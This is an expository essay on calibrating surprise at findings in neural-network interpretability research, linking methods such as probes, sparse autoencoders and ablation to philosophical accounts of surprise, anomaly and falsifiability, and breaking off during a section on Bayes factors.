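# How interpretability researchers should calibrate surprise at findings about neural networks

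## Neurons, features and circuits, and what researchers expect of them

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained neural networks, the systems behind chatbots, image classifiers and programs that predict the shapes of proteins. They examine a network's internal numbers to try to work out what it computes, and they often find things they did not expect. Such a finding may be a reason to change a theory of how networks work, or it may be an accident of one network or of the tool used to study it. Researchers have trouble telling which, because they seldom had a well-founded expectation to begin with.

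### What a network is made of

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, its weights. It turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Its developers choose the architecture (which operations follow which), the training data, a loss function that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and a learning rule. Training starts from random weights and applies the same kind of small correction over and over. In the simplest case the correction is

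θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the weights and L for the loss. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training lowers the loss by taking a small step in the opposite direction, without anyone choosing individual weights. The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

The operations are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. A neuron is one unit of a hidden layer, which sits between the input and the output. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, which in many networks replaces negative sums with zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation on that input. A layer of 500 neurons thus turns an input into a list of 500 activations, which researchers treat as a point in a 500-dimensional space called the activation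 space.

Most language models are transformers, an architecture with one further part that matters here. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state of the stream after layer ℓ as a sum, leaving out a rescaling step:

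h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

The term h_0 is the initial encoding of the tokens. The Attn terms come from attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's. The MLP terms come from blocks of neurons that work on each position separately. Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can remove one or replace it with another and still run the rest of the network.

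A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, for instance that a picture contains a curve or that a text is in French. Researchers often take a feature to be a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed weighted combination of neurons, and measure how strongly the feature is present by how far the activations extend along that direction. A single neuron is the simplest such direction. Some neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to several apparently unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. This is geometrically possible because a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles.

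Both ideas are still hypotheses. Barez and colleagues list them among four core assumptions of the field that nobody has rigorously proved. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field lacks even a satisfying formal definition of "feature".

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. A standard example involves two attention heads processing a text that contains "Harry Potter" and, some lines later, "Harry" again. At the position of "Potter", the first head writes into the residual stream that the preceding token was "Harry". When "Harry" appears again, a head in a later layer uses this information to attend to that position and raises the probability of "Potter" as the next token. These two kinds of head are enough to produce the behaviour in a small transformer with two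 layers and no MLP blocks, but in larger models other components are also involved.

### How researchers look inside

The simplest way to study a neuron is to run many inputs through the network and look at those that activate the neuron most. If they all show dog heads, the obvious guess is that the neuron detects dog heads, but this guess relies on a person's judgment of what the inputs have in common. Sharkey and colleagues describe a study of the language model BERT in which annotators gave very different meanings to the same directions in activation space, depending on which dataset the examples came from. They also point out that people can often find a plausible interpretation for arbitrarily chosen directions.

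To build a probe, a researcher chooses a property, such as whether a word is a noun, labels a set of inputs for it, and trains a simple classifier to predict the labels from the network's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about the property. This doesn't show that the network uses the information, because a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. Probes can only find properties that somebody thought to look for, so a surprising result is usually that a probe finds a property where nobody expected it, or fails to find one where everybody did.

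Sparse autoencoders can turn up features that nobody had on a list. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller model trained to rewrite a network's activations as a few active features chosen from a large dictionary. An encoder E turns the activations h into a longer list of feature strengths z, a decoder D tries to rebuild h from z, and training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with z = E(h)

The first term penalises errors in the copy. The second penalises the sum of the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. If the layer has 1,000 dimensions and the dictionary is eight times as large, each input is represented by a handful of active entries out of 8,000. A person or another model then names each entry based on the inputs that activate it.

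The dictionary's reconstructions are never perfect, and the loss can be large. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with about a tenth of the computing power. The dictionary also depends on the text used to train it. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders trained on general text had no good entry for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chat conversations did. The method also assumes that activations are sums of a few directions, which is something many would like to learn from it. Barez and colleagues note that it can return interpretable features even where there is no superposition to undo, so finding such features is weak evidence that the network was in superposition.

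Unlike these methods, ablation changes the network. The researcher switches off a component, by setting its activation to zero or to an average value, and measures how the network's behaviour changes. If the network can no longer do a task, the component was probably needed for it. This isn't certain, because a zeroed activation can put later layers in a state that never occurred in training, and they may fail for that reason alone. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend ablating randomly chosen components of the same size for comparison.

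Activation patching is gentler, since it replaces an activation with one that the same network produced on another input. Take the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". The researcher runs the French prompt, but at one component inserts the activation from the Italian one, and watches whether the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome". If M is the strength of the network's preference for "Rome" over "Paris", the usual score is

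(M_patched − M_France) / (M_Italy − M_France)

Suppose M is −4 on the French prompt, +4 on the Italian one and +2 after the patch. The score is then 6/8, or 0.75, and the component carries much of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. The score does not measure the information they share. For example, a component that indicates the answer must be a city is active in the same way in both runs, so patching it has no effect.

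### Why expectations are weak

Researchers have all this equipment and can inspect every weight, but they mostly do not know, even roughly, what they will find. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes networks as grown rather than built. An engineer who opens up a pump has a blueprint, or can at least assume that somebody had one. No blueprint exists for a network's algorithm. Researchers know the network's arithmetic exactly, but they have to discover the algorithm it implements.

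Very many internal arrangements can produce the same behaviour, so knowing what a network does narrows down how it works less than one would hope. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) found many incompatible explanations that fitted perfectly, even in networks small enough for researchers to check every candidate.

A good theory could make up for this by predicting which arrangement training will arrive at, but no accepted theory does. Even the optimistic *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) says that no unified framework explains why or how networks learn what they do. The successes it cites concern coarse quantities, such as the sharpness of the loss, meaning how steeply it curves around the current weights. Under plain gradient descent, sharpness tends to climb to 2/η, where η is the learning rate,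 and then hover there. That value is special because, on a simple bowl-shaped loss, any greater curvature makes each step overshoot by more than the last. A steady measurement of five times 2/η would therefore be a definite discrepancy to explain. There is no comparable number for how many neurons in a given layer should respond to curves, or to two things at once.

Interpretability researchers rely on working assumptions. Simon and colleagues list several: features are directions, features and circuits have identifiable locations, each is active on only a small share of inputs, and complicated computations are built from simpler ones. These assumptions are reasonable and have been useful in many cases, but they come without a statement of when they should hold. The same is true of the hope that different networks develop similar internals. Similar features do recur across networks, but the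 extent of the similarity is unknown and depends on how it is measured.

In practice, expectations come from intuition. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) are unusually open about theirs in *Zoom In*, a founding essay of the circuits approach. Before they traced the connections between neurons in an image classifier, they expected "something quite messy", but they found orderly structures. Some neurons were of a kind one might have guessed, such as curve detectors. Others puzzled them at first, such as neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of their field of view and coarse detail on the other. On reflection, these made sense as a way to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. But "quite messy" is a loose forecast, reported after the fact, and the essay doesn't specify how much order would have contradicted it. Readers can therefore tell that the team was surprised,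 but they have little basis for judging how surprised it should have been.

### A neuron that responds to cats and cars

A researcher who expects each neuron to stand for one thing might sort a photo collection by one neuron's activation and find a mixture of cat faces and the fronts of cars at the top. Olah and colleagues describe a real neuron like this. The mixture could reflect a fact about all networks, about this network, or about the tool she used.

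If neurons in networks generally behave like this, her theory is wrong and she has to give it up or restrict it. If only this network does, the cause may be something in its training data or an unlucky set of starting weights. The mixture may also come from the procedure. The collection may contain many pictures of cats sitting on car bonnets, or the neuron may respond to a pair of round shiny things side by side, which is one property but looks like two to a person who sorts pictures by subject.

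She can either *revise* her theory, which means changing it because of the finding, or *absorb* the finding. To absorb a finding is to keep the theory and attribute the finding to chance, the method, an incidental detail, or an auxiliary assumption (an extra premise needed to get from the theory to a prediction). Absorbing has a bad reputation because people also use it to protect theories they should abandon, but it is often the right thing to do.

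Caples and Neuhaus, writing on the forum LessWrong, describe how widely activation sizes differ across the dimensions of a transformer's residual stream. This is surprising because nothing in the transformer's mathematics distinguishes one dimension from another, so the sizes should be about the same. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had earlier ruled out several causes and suspected Adam, a common learning rule that rescales the correction to each weight separately. If they were right, the account of the architecture is still correct, and the error was the unstated assumption that training also treats all dimensions alike.

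It also matters whether the surprise is about the network's behaviour (the outputs it gives for particular inputs), its internal mechanism (the steps by which it produces them), or the output of the research method, such as a sheet of top-ranking photos, a probe's accuracy or an entry in a dictionary. One of these can be surprising when another isn't. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Such a model labels ordinary holiday snaps correctly, as expected, but does so by an unexpected mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw a related distinction between an explanation that only reproduces a network's outputs and one that also matches its intermediate steps.

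The researcher with the cats and cars has only the output of a method, a sheet of photos. The network may behave normally, labelling cats as cats and cars as cars. That one neuron takes part in recognising both is a claim about mechanism, which she has not tested yet. Barez and colleagues count a neuron as polysemantic only if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and if intervening on those activations changes the network's behaviour with respect to both. By that standard, her photos are a reason to run an ablation but don't yet show that the neuron is polysemantic. Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has too often skipped this step and treated hypotheses as conclusions.

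## What makes a finding surprising, and when it counts against a theory

The researcher with the sheet of cat faces and car fronts is surprised, but so far this shows only that she expected something else. To decide whether her surprise bears on her theory, she needs to know what kind of surprise it is. Philosophers have studied this question for decades, mostly using dice, coins and lotteries as examples, and their answers would lead her to somewhat different conclusions.

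### Rare and surprising

A low probability is not enough to make a finding surprising. Suppose a researcher has 10,000 photographs and lists, in order, the nine that activate a neuron most. She could get any of about 10³⁶ lists. Even if she expects the photographs to share a subject, each particular list is very improbable, yet she was bound to get one of them. The list would be just as hard to predict if the neuron were an ordinary dog-head detector.

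In 1948, the mathematician Warren Weaver distinguished surprising events from rare ones. His numerical index, explained in *A surprising result about surprise index* (Cook, 2024), compares the probability of what happened with the probabilities of everything else that might have happened. If a million outcomes are equally likely, each is rare but none is surprising. Meeting a person with one leg is surprising because nearly everybody has two.

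To use this, the researcher has to decide what counts as an outcome. If she sorts results into "one subject" and "several subjects", and thought the former much more likely, a sheet with several subjects is surprising. If she sorts them by which two subjects appear, a thousand possible subjects give 499,500 pairs, and cats with cars is no more surprising than teapots with bridges. So the result is surprising because the sheet has two subjects, while the particular pair is merely rare.

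### Horwich's rival hypotheses

Weaver's comparison takes the probabilities as given. Paul Horwich's account of surprise, in *Probability and Evidence* (1982, reissued in 2016), covers events that make us doubt them. For Horwich, an improbable event E is surprising if it casts serious doubt on the assumptions C that made it look improbable. This usually happens because a rival assumption K, itself not too unlikely, would have made E probable. Ten fives in a row from an ordinary-looking die are surprising because the die may be loaded. The sequence 1642346124 is exactly as improbable if the die is fair, but it isn't surprising because it gives us no reason to suspect the die.

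For the researcher, C includes the belief that each neuron stands for one thing and the belief that her photographs are a fair sample. One rival hypothesis is that the collection is full of cats sitting on car bonnets. Suppose she gave this a 1 per cent chance beforehand, thought that such a collection would produce a mixed sheet nine times in ten, and put the overall chance of a mixed sheet at 1 per cent. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the bonnet hypothesis is now 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.01, or 90 per cent, so she should look through the collection.

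The philosopher Dan Baras examines the account with the same numbers in *Why Do Certain States of Affairs Call Out for Explanation?* (2019), and points out that Horwich's wording contains two definitions. E is surprising either if it makes C much less probable, or if some rival K would make E probable. Horwich told Baras that he regards the first as his official view. A finding can meet the first definition but not the second if it discredits C when nobody has a good rival to offer. This is common in interpretability, where people often become convinced that their picture of a network is wrong long before they have another one.

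The definition in terms of rivals also needs a limit on what may serve as K. Without one, a magician with a fondness for 1642346124 would make that sequence surprising too, just as "this neuron detects exactly these nine photographs" would make every sheet surprising. Horwich's limit is that K must have a non-negligible probability to start with, but this runs into some awkward arithmetic. The laws of probability require that

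P(E | K) ≤ P(E) / P(K)

If E has a probability of 0.001 and K has a probability of 0.01, the probability of E given K is at most 0.1, so K hardly makes E likely. Baras notes that this is less of a problem if E only has to be improbable given C, not improbable overall.

### Harker's objection

Harker (2012), in *A Surprise for Horwich*, agrees that surprising events are improbable and that improbability alone doesn't make an event surprising, but rejects Horwich's further condition. On Horwich's account, surprise should disappear once all the rivals are conclusively ruled out, but it seems to grow. If an infallible oracle certifies that the die is fair and it still lands on five ten times running, we are more astonished than before. The same goes for the neuron. The sheet becomes more puzzling as the researcher rules out each rival, first finding no cats on bonnets in her collection, then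 finding that pairs of round shiny objects don't explain it either.

Harker's replacement puts a violated expectation at the centre. E is surprising if it is improbable given the background beliefs C, and if those beliefs also support some expectation A that E contradicts:

P(E | C) ≈ 0, P(A | C) is high, and P(A and E) = 0

For the researcher, A is "the top photographs will share a subject", and the mixed sheet contradicts it. This account is probably the closest to how scientists talk. Its weakness is that "E will not happen" is also highly probable and contradicts E. The researcher was practically certain not to get the exact nine photographs she got, so every sheet is surprising again unless Harker can say which beliefs count as expectations.

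In *Calling for Explanation* (2020), Baras discusses this problem and takes "expectation" to mean what a person ought to expect, regardless of what she actually expects. This is a demanding standard for interpretability. If the researcher expected one subject per neuron because earlier neurons in the same network behaved that way, the mixed sheet contradicts an expectation she had evidence for. If she expected it because it would have made her job easier, she had no such evidence, and the sheet contradicts only what she hoped to find.

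### What calls for an explanation

Baras thinks Harker's objection confuses a feeling with a reason. A lottery winner is amazed but has no reason to think anything but luck was involved. Someone who has watched a coin land heads a thousand times is not amazed by the next head, but still has strong reason to believe that something explains the run. In the oracle case, we would be astonished but should still attribute the ten fives to chance. If the question is which facts give us reason to believe in an explanation, Harker's case does not undermine Horwich's account.

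Baras rejects this account anyway. We doubt that the die is fair because a fair die would make the ten fives a coincidence, and we already find a coincidence hard to believe. The doubt depends on the judgement that the run needs explaining, so it can't be the source of that judgement. The version with rival hypotheses tends to give the right answers, but it gets them from ordinary probability theory, without using surprise. So when a researcher can name the rivals and give them rough probabilities, as with the cats on bonnets, she doesn't need a theory of surprise, though she does need one when she can't name them.

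In *Calling for Explanation*, Baras defends George Schlesinger's proposal that a fact calls for explanation if it belongs to a type of fact that is itself improbable. If a die lands 12345612345612345612, the result calls for explanation because few of the possible sequences are orderly. A result like 21454523332651115654 doesn't, because nearly all the possible sequences are messy. Disorder can also call for explanation, as it would if a thrown stone flew off in random zigzags. This makes the proposal useful in interpretability, where both order and disorder can be surprising. Olah and colleagues expected a mess of connections and found order, while the researcher had the opposite surprise.

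On this account, a type can also become familiar and still call for explanation. If a die keeps landing 343434, after a few hundred throws we expect the pattern to continue, but it needs explaining just as much as before. In such cases, Baras judges the probability only from what was known about the circumstances, without the record of outcomes. Experienced researchers have seen many neurons like the cats-and-cars one and are no longer surprised by them, but these neurons may still need explaining.

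It is hard to say what a type is. Every sheet of photographs belongs to the type "sheets identical to this one", which is extremely improbable. Schlesinger answered that working scientists recognise the relevant types at once, without a definition. Baras supports this by pointing out that we rely on the same ability elsewhere. For example, an insurer who estimates a man's chance of living another eleven years has to decide which people he resembles, and insurers manage to do this. Baras also argues that if expectations always concern types, Harker's definition and Schlesinger's pick out the same facts.

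Schlesinger's confidence about working scientists is hard to extend to interpretability, however. Insurers have mortality tables, and people who study dice agree about what a pattern is, but interpretability has no satisfactory definition of a feature. The researcher's type is "responds to unrelated subjects", and she judges what is unrelated as a person who sorts photographs by subject. The network might group cats' eyes with headlamps as naturally as she groups tabbies with Siamese.

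### Surprise that is fitting but beside the point

*What Makes Something Surprising?*, a later paper by Baras and Oded Na'aman, examines the feeling of surprise itself. It argues that a fact merits surprise if it was unexpected, it was right not to expect it, and it matters to the person concerned. A fact can matter in several ways. It is not surprising that a couple named Robinson won a lottery, although the odds were 292 million to one. It would be surprising if they were your friends, if Nostradamus had named them centuries ago, or if they had won $533 million on their 53rd anniversary with their 533rd ticket.

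Only the Nostradamus case is a reason to change important beliefs about how the world works. The anniversary case is surprising for what Baras and Na'aman call its aesthetic quality, and a friend's win is surprising because it changes someone's life. A sheet on which cats' eyes line up with headlamps is a striking picture, and if the researcher wrote in her grant application that neurons have single meanings, it also affects her personally. She may be right to be surprised for both reasons, even if the sheet doesn't count against any theory. In *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018) reserve the word "surprising" for cases like the Nostradamus one, in which an observation undermines an existing model and points to a different cause.

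Baras and Na'aman also explain why they prefer to speak of expectations rather than probabilities. The sum 0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0002 + 0.00003 + 0.000005 + …, built from the Fibonacci numbers, is exactly 1/89. This is a necessary truth, so its probability is 1, yet it is surprising. Neural networks are a similar case. A neuron's activation on a photograph follows from the weights and the pixels by arithmetic, so a person who has both already has, in a sense, all the information. She is surprised by a consequence of it that she couldn't foresee.

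Expectations about single neurons also don't add up to an expectation about many. Martin Smith argues in *Why Throwing 92 Heads in a Row Is Not Surprising* (2017) that if each throw of a fair coin is unsurprising and the throws are independent, the whole run is unsurprising too. Baras and Na'aman reply that a person can be indifferent between heads and tails on every throw and still firmly expect a mixture. Suppose each neuron in a layer is equally likely to prefer lines that lean left or right, independently of the others. One neuron that prefers left is unsurprising, but the chance that 92 out of 92 do is about one in 5 × 10²⁷. A researcher who inspects neurons one at a time, looking for an odd one, could easily miss this pattern.

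### A test hits more than the theory

Suppose now that a finding is surprising in the sense that matters and contradicts what a theory led people to expect. It still isn't clear that the theory is wrong. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis by itself. A prediction O follows from the hypothesis H only with the help of auxiliary assumptions:

(H and A₁ and A₂ and …) → O

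If O fails, we can deduce that something on the left is false, but not which part. In 1951, the philosopher W. V. Quine extended this point to our beliefs as a whole, arguing that we can keep any statement by making large enough changes to the others. Philosophers now call the combined point the Duhem–Quine thesis.

A researcher who expects a language model to represent the tense of a sentence might train a probe that fails to detect it. The model may not represent tense, but the probe may also be too simple to read it, many labels in the dataset may be wrong, or she may have searched single neurons for something that lies along a direction involving hundreds of them. In the case of Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves from a board game, the problem was how researchers had described the board.

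Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, discuss a neuron that one team had found in a language model. This "sentiment neuron" tracked whether a product review was positive or negative. If the model used it to judge reviews, ablating it should have damaged that ability, but when another team ablated it, the effect was minimal. Either the model didn't rely on the neuron, or other neurons carried the same information and took over, and the result doesn't show which.

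How much each belief should suffer depends on how firmly one held it. Suppose a researcher was 90 per cent confident that the model used the neuron (H) and 60 per cent confident that nothing else could take over (A), and treated the two as independent. The ablation rules out the case in which both are true, which had a probability of 0.54. That leaves

- H true and A false: 0.36
- H false and A true: 0.06
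- both false: 0.04

If the failed ablation is equally likely in all of these cases, her confidence in H becomes 0.36/0.46, or 78 per cent, and her confidence in A becomes 0.06/0.46, or 13 per cent. Nearly all the doubt falls on A, the auxiliary assumption. Had she been 60 per cent sure of H and 90 per cent sure of A, her confidence in H would have fallen to 13 per cent and her confidence in A to 78 per cent. Had she begun at 50 per cent for both, each would have fallen to a third, and she could not tell from the experiment which to give up. Interpretability researchers are often in nearly this last position. They know that the hypothesis or an auxiliary assumption is wrong, but have little reason to suspect one more than the other.

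### When scientists hold on

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn described most research, which he called normal science, as work within a paradigm, a shared body of theory, methods and model solutions. Scientists treat a result that doesn't fit, an anomaly, as a puzzle to solve within the paradigm, and they often leave it for later. For example, Newton's theory at first gave only about half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point in its orbit closest to the earth. The discrepancy lasted some sixty years, and a few people proposed changing the law of gravity before Alexis Clairaut showed around 1750 that the error was in the calculation.

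Kuhn thought this patience was mostly justified. Anomalies become serious when they conflict with a paradigm's basic principles, block an important application, or remain unexplained after good scientists have worked on them for long enough. Even then, scientists don't abandon the paradigm until they have another. He also held that scientists can recognize anomalies only if they have precise expectations, which a paradigm gives them.

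In 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to distinguish reasonable patience with a theory from stubbornness. Scientists protect the core of a theory by adjusting the assumptions around it. Lakatos called an adjustment progressive if it makes new predictions and at least some of them come true, and degenerating if it only removes the conflict with the evidence. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. In 1846 observers found Neptune within a degree of where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated it should be. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever confirmed a sighting, and the explanation turned out to require general relativity. Both adjustments proposed an unseen planet, so astronomers needed further observations to tell which was progressive.

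The researcher can protect "one neuron, one thing" in either way. She might say that her neuron detects a single concept for which people have no word. That explanation fits cats and cars, but it would fit teapots and bridges just as well. Or she might say that the neuron detects two round shiny things side by side, like a cat's eyes or a car's headlights. Then spectacles and binoculars should activate it, and cats with their eyes shut should not. Lakatos's standard allows her to try this second defense, but she should drop it if binoculars don't activate the neuron.

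Mayo (2014) argues in *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts* that data are good evidence for a hypothesis if they fit it and so good a fit would have been very improbable were the hypothesis false. She calls this the severity requirement, and it doesn't depend on whether the prediction came first. When somebody dented her car, she found the culprit by looking for a tail fin that matched the dent. Although she had used the dent to arrive at the hypothesis, the perfect match, with silver paint chips on the fin, was still excellent evidence for it.

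A neuron's label usually fails this test. People can often find a plausible reading even of an arbitrary direction, so the label would fit about as well even if it were wrong. The researcher could do better by naming the neuron from half of her photographs, then asking a colleague who knows only the name to predict which photographs in the other half activate it.

Mayo applies the same standard to excuses. Immanuel Velikovsky held that cataclysms had struck the ancient world, and when a people that kept careful records mentioned none, he blamed collective amnesia. This could excuse any missing record, whether or not anyone had forgotten anything. Mayo contrasts it with the eclipse of 1919, when one set of photographic plates seemed to contradict general relativity. Astronomers also made an excuse, blaming the instrument, but they could show from the plates that the sun's heat had expanded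 the mirror unevenly. An analysis of undistorted plates would not have shown that.

"The sparse autoencoder must have missed it" can be either kind of excuse. If researchers say it whenever an expected feature fails to appear, it is like Velikovsky's appeal to amnesia. The missing feature for refusing harmful requests is closer to the case of the eclipse plates, because it appeared once researchers trained the autoencoder on chat conversations. If the model had lacked the feature, changing the autoencoder's training text should not have produced it.

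### Whether interpretability has anomalies

All of this assumes that interpretability has a theory to protect, which Olah and colleagues doubt. *Zoom In* calls the field pre-paradigmatic, Kuhn's term for one whose practitioners don't yet agree on what they are studying or how to judge results. Some want a score, as in the rest of machine learning, and others want evidence that an explanation helps its users. Olah and colleagues would rather study networks as biologists study organisms, and they note that early microscopists learned a great deal from drawings of cells. If they are right that the field has no paradigm, Kuhn's argument implies that its odd observations aren't yet anomalies, and they can pile up for years without counting against any theory.

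Morcos and Leavitt think the main obstacle to progress is a shortage of falsifiable hypotheses. They take a bad hypothesis and improve it in steps. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks function is untestable, because nobody can say what would make it false. "If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons" is testable, but finding some proves little unless we know how many to expect by chance. It is better to predict that ablating selective neurons lowers accuracy. Their strongest version is that ablating neurons selective for curves will hurt accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. They pair it with a competing hypothesis, that ablating a direction spread over many neurons will hurt accuracy more.

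For the cats-and-cars neuron, a hypothesis of this strength would be that ablating it makes the network worse at recognising both cats and cars, by more than ablating a typical neuron does, but doesn't affect its recognition of teapots. This prediction could certainly fail, but Duhem's problem would remain. Morcos and Leavitt's own examples show that a sharply stated hypothesis isn't always enough and that the experiment sometimes has to change too. Ablation experiments had suggested that neurons selective for one class of image were no more important than the rest, but an ablation removes a neuron from a network that was trained with it in place, so it can't show whether the network could have done as well without developing such neurons. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on selectivity, and these performed about as well as networks trained without it, and sometimes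 better.

Testing falsifiable hypotheses also rules out too few of them. No further test of fit could have distinguished between the incompatible explanations that Méloux and colleagues found. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who also require explanations to be falsifiable, therefore propose comparing them by explanatory virtues, qualities that philosophers of science have long looked for in a good explanation. These include simplicity, the ability to account for several findings at once, and being hard to vary, which means that one can't change the details and still explain the same thing. The concept without a name is a poor explanation by these standards, since it would explain any sheet of photographs. The round shiny pair is a much better one. But the virtues can conflict, and researchers have no agreed measure of how simple an explanation of a network is, so careful researchers may rank the same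 explanations differently.

Olah and colleagues agree with Morcos and Leavitt more than the word "pre-paradigmatic" suggests. They argue that claims about a small circuit are falsifiable, because someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights. At that scale, interpretability does have anomalies. If a researcher says that a certain neuron detects curves, and editing the weights doesn't have the effect she predicted, the result counts against her account of the circuit. But a finding can't clearly count against a broad claim, such as that networks consist of features, as long as researchers can stretch the definition of a feature to fit whatever they find.

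### Following surprises freely

At this stage, researchers should keep browsing rather than switch to starting with hypotheses. A hypothesis drawn from a very vague expectation is close to arbitrary, and refuting it teaches little. Browsing has also found things that nobody would have thought to test for, such as the neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. Adrian Currie's *The Argument from Surprise* treats the capacity for "productive surprise" as a virtue of scientific investigations. On his account, an investigation has this capacity if its results can conflict with what researchers have grounds to expect, and if those expectations concern a wide range of subjects. Examining a large network without a fixed question meets the second condition well, but how well it meets the first depends on the expectations that people bring to it. Morcos and Leavitt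 themselves call intuition an indispensable first step.

Browsing becomes a problem when someone reports the result as though it had passed a test. In Mayo's example, a researcher searches 20 factors for a correlation. Even if no correlation is real, more than half of such searches will find at least one that looks statistically significant. Networks offer far more than 20 places to look. If a striking pattern appears by accident in one neuron out of a thousand, a researcher who browses 25,000 neurons will find about 25 with such a pattern, and those are the ones she will show people. Such a search also tends to pick out mistakes, because a mislabelled dataset or an error in the code can produce stranger results than the network does.

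Attractive pictures make this worse. Morcos and Leavitt advise that "skepticism should be proportional to the feeling of intuitiveness", and they describe a hypothetical neuron that responds to visual noise, like the static on an untuned television. A program that searches for the image that most activates the neuron may return a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the noise the neuron responds to. Anyone who saw only the square would form a clear but mistaken idea of the neuron.

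The researcher can therefore base her hypothesis on the cats and cars in the sheet, as long as she tests it on other data. Collecting that data is easier for her than for most scientists. She can test the same neuron on ten thousand new photographs in an afternoon, whereas the astronomers of 1919 had to wait for another eclipse.

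## Putting numbers on surprise when the prior is diffuse

To say how surprising a finding is, a researcher has to say how probable it was, and usually she can't. If asked beforehand how many neurons in a layer would respond to two unrelated subjects, she might have said "anywhere from none to all of them". A person's prior is the set of probabilities she assigns before seeing the evidence. This researcher's prior is diffuse, meaning that it is spread thinly over many possibilities and favours none of them much. The standard measures of surprise still work with a diffuse prior, but they can give odd results.

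### Surprisal and the surprise index

The surprisal of an outcome with probability p is

surprisal = −log₂ p

Surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. UMSL's teaching page *Examples of Surprisal* gives one bit for a head that you called in advance, three bits for three heads on three coins, and about 24 bits for winning a lottery. The measure is convenient because the surprisals of independent events add up.

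But surprisal measures only how unlikely a result was. Suppose the layer has 999 neurons and the researcher thinks every count from 0 to 999 is equally likely. Whatever count she finds will then have a surprisal of about 10 bits, the same as ten heads in a row.

Weaver's surprise index corrects for this. For outcomes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the index of outcome i is

Sᵢ = (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²) / pᵢ

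The numerator is the average probability of whatever outcome occurs. An index of 50 means that the outcome was 50 times less probable than the outcomes of this process are on average. With a thousand equally likely counts, the numerator is 1000 × 0.001², or 0.001, which is also the probability of each count, so every count scores 1. The base-2 logarithm of the index is the surprisal of the outcome minus the collision entropy of the forecast, −log₂ Σp², which measures how spread out the forecast was. Here both are about 10 bits, so the difference is zero.

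A sharper forecast gives a different result. If the researcher expects about 100 such neurons and uses a Poisson distribution with that mean, which puts most of its weight between 80 and 120, a count of 137 has an index of about 380. Calculating the index requires summing the squares of the Poisson probabilities. Cook recounts that Weaver spent hours trying to do this and gave it up as "a dreadfully sticky mess". R. M. Redheffer solved the problem in 1951, and for a large mean λ the sum is close to 1/(2√(πλ)).

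With a flat prior, nothing is surprising until the researcher groups the outcomes, as she did with her sheet of photographs, and the groups can then have absurd scores. Suppose the sheet could show any one of a thousand subjects or any pair of them, which makes 500,500 possible sheets, all equally likely. A sheet of cats and cars scores 1, and so does a sheet of dogs alone. If she now sorts the sheets into "one subject" and "two subjects", the second group has 99.8 per cent of the probability. The cats-and-cars neuron still scores about 1, but an ordinary dog detector scores about 500. Few researchers would accept this, which shows that they were never indifferent between the sheets. If she gives the one-subject group 99 per cent instead, a sheet with two subjects scores 98. Being indifferent at one level of detail means having a strong opinion at another, so she has to decide at which level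 she trusts her opinion, preferably before she looks at the sheet.

There is also no general rule for how high a surprise index must be to cause concern. Williamson, Almond and Mislevy (2013), in *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables*, used the index and two other scores to look for mistakes in a statistical model of how people's skills affect their test results. They simulated data from the model many times, recorded the scores, and treated a score as suspicious if it fell outside the middle 95 per cent of those recorded. They could do this because their model made definite predictions, but an interpretability researcher with a diffuse prior has no such model to simulate.

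### Comparing two hypotheses

The surprise index judges a finding by a single forecast. A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses by how probable each of them made the finding:

Bayes factor = P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

To update, one multiplies the earlier odds of H₁ against H₂ by this number.

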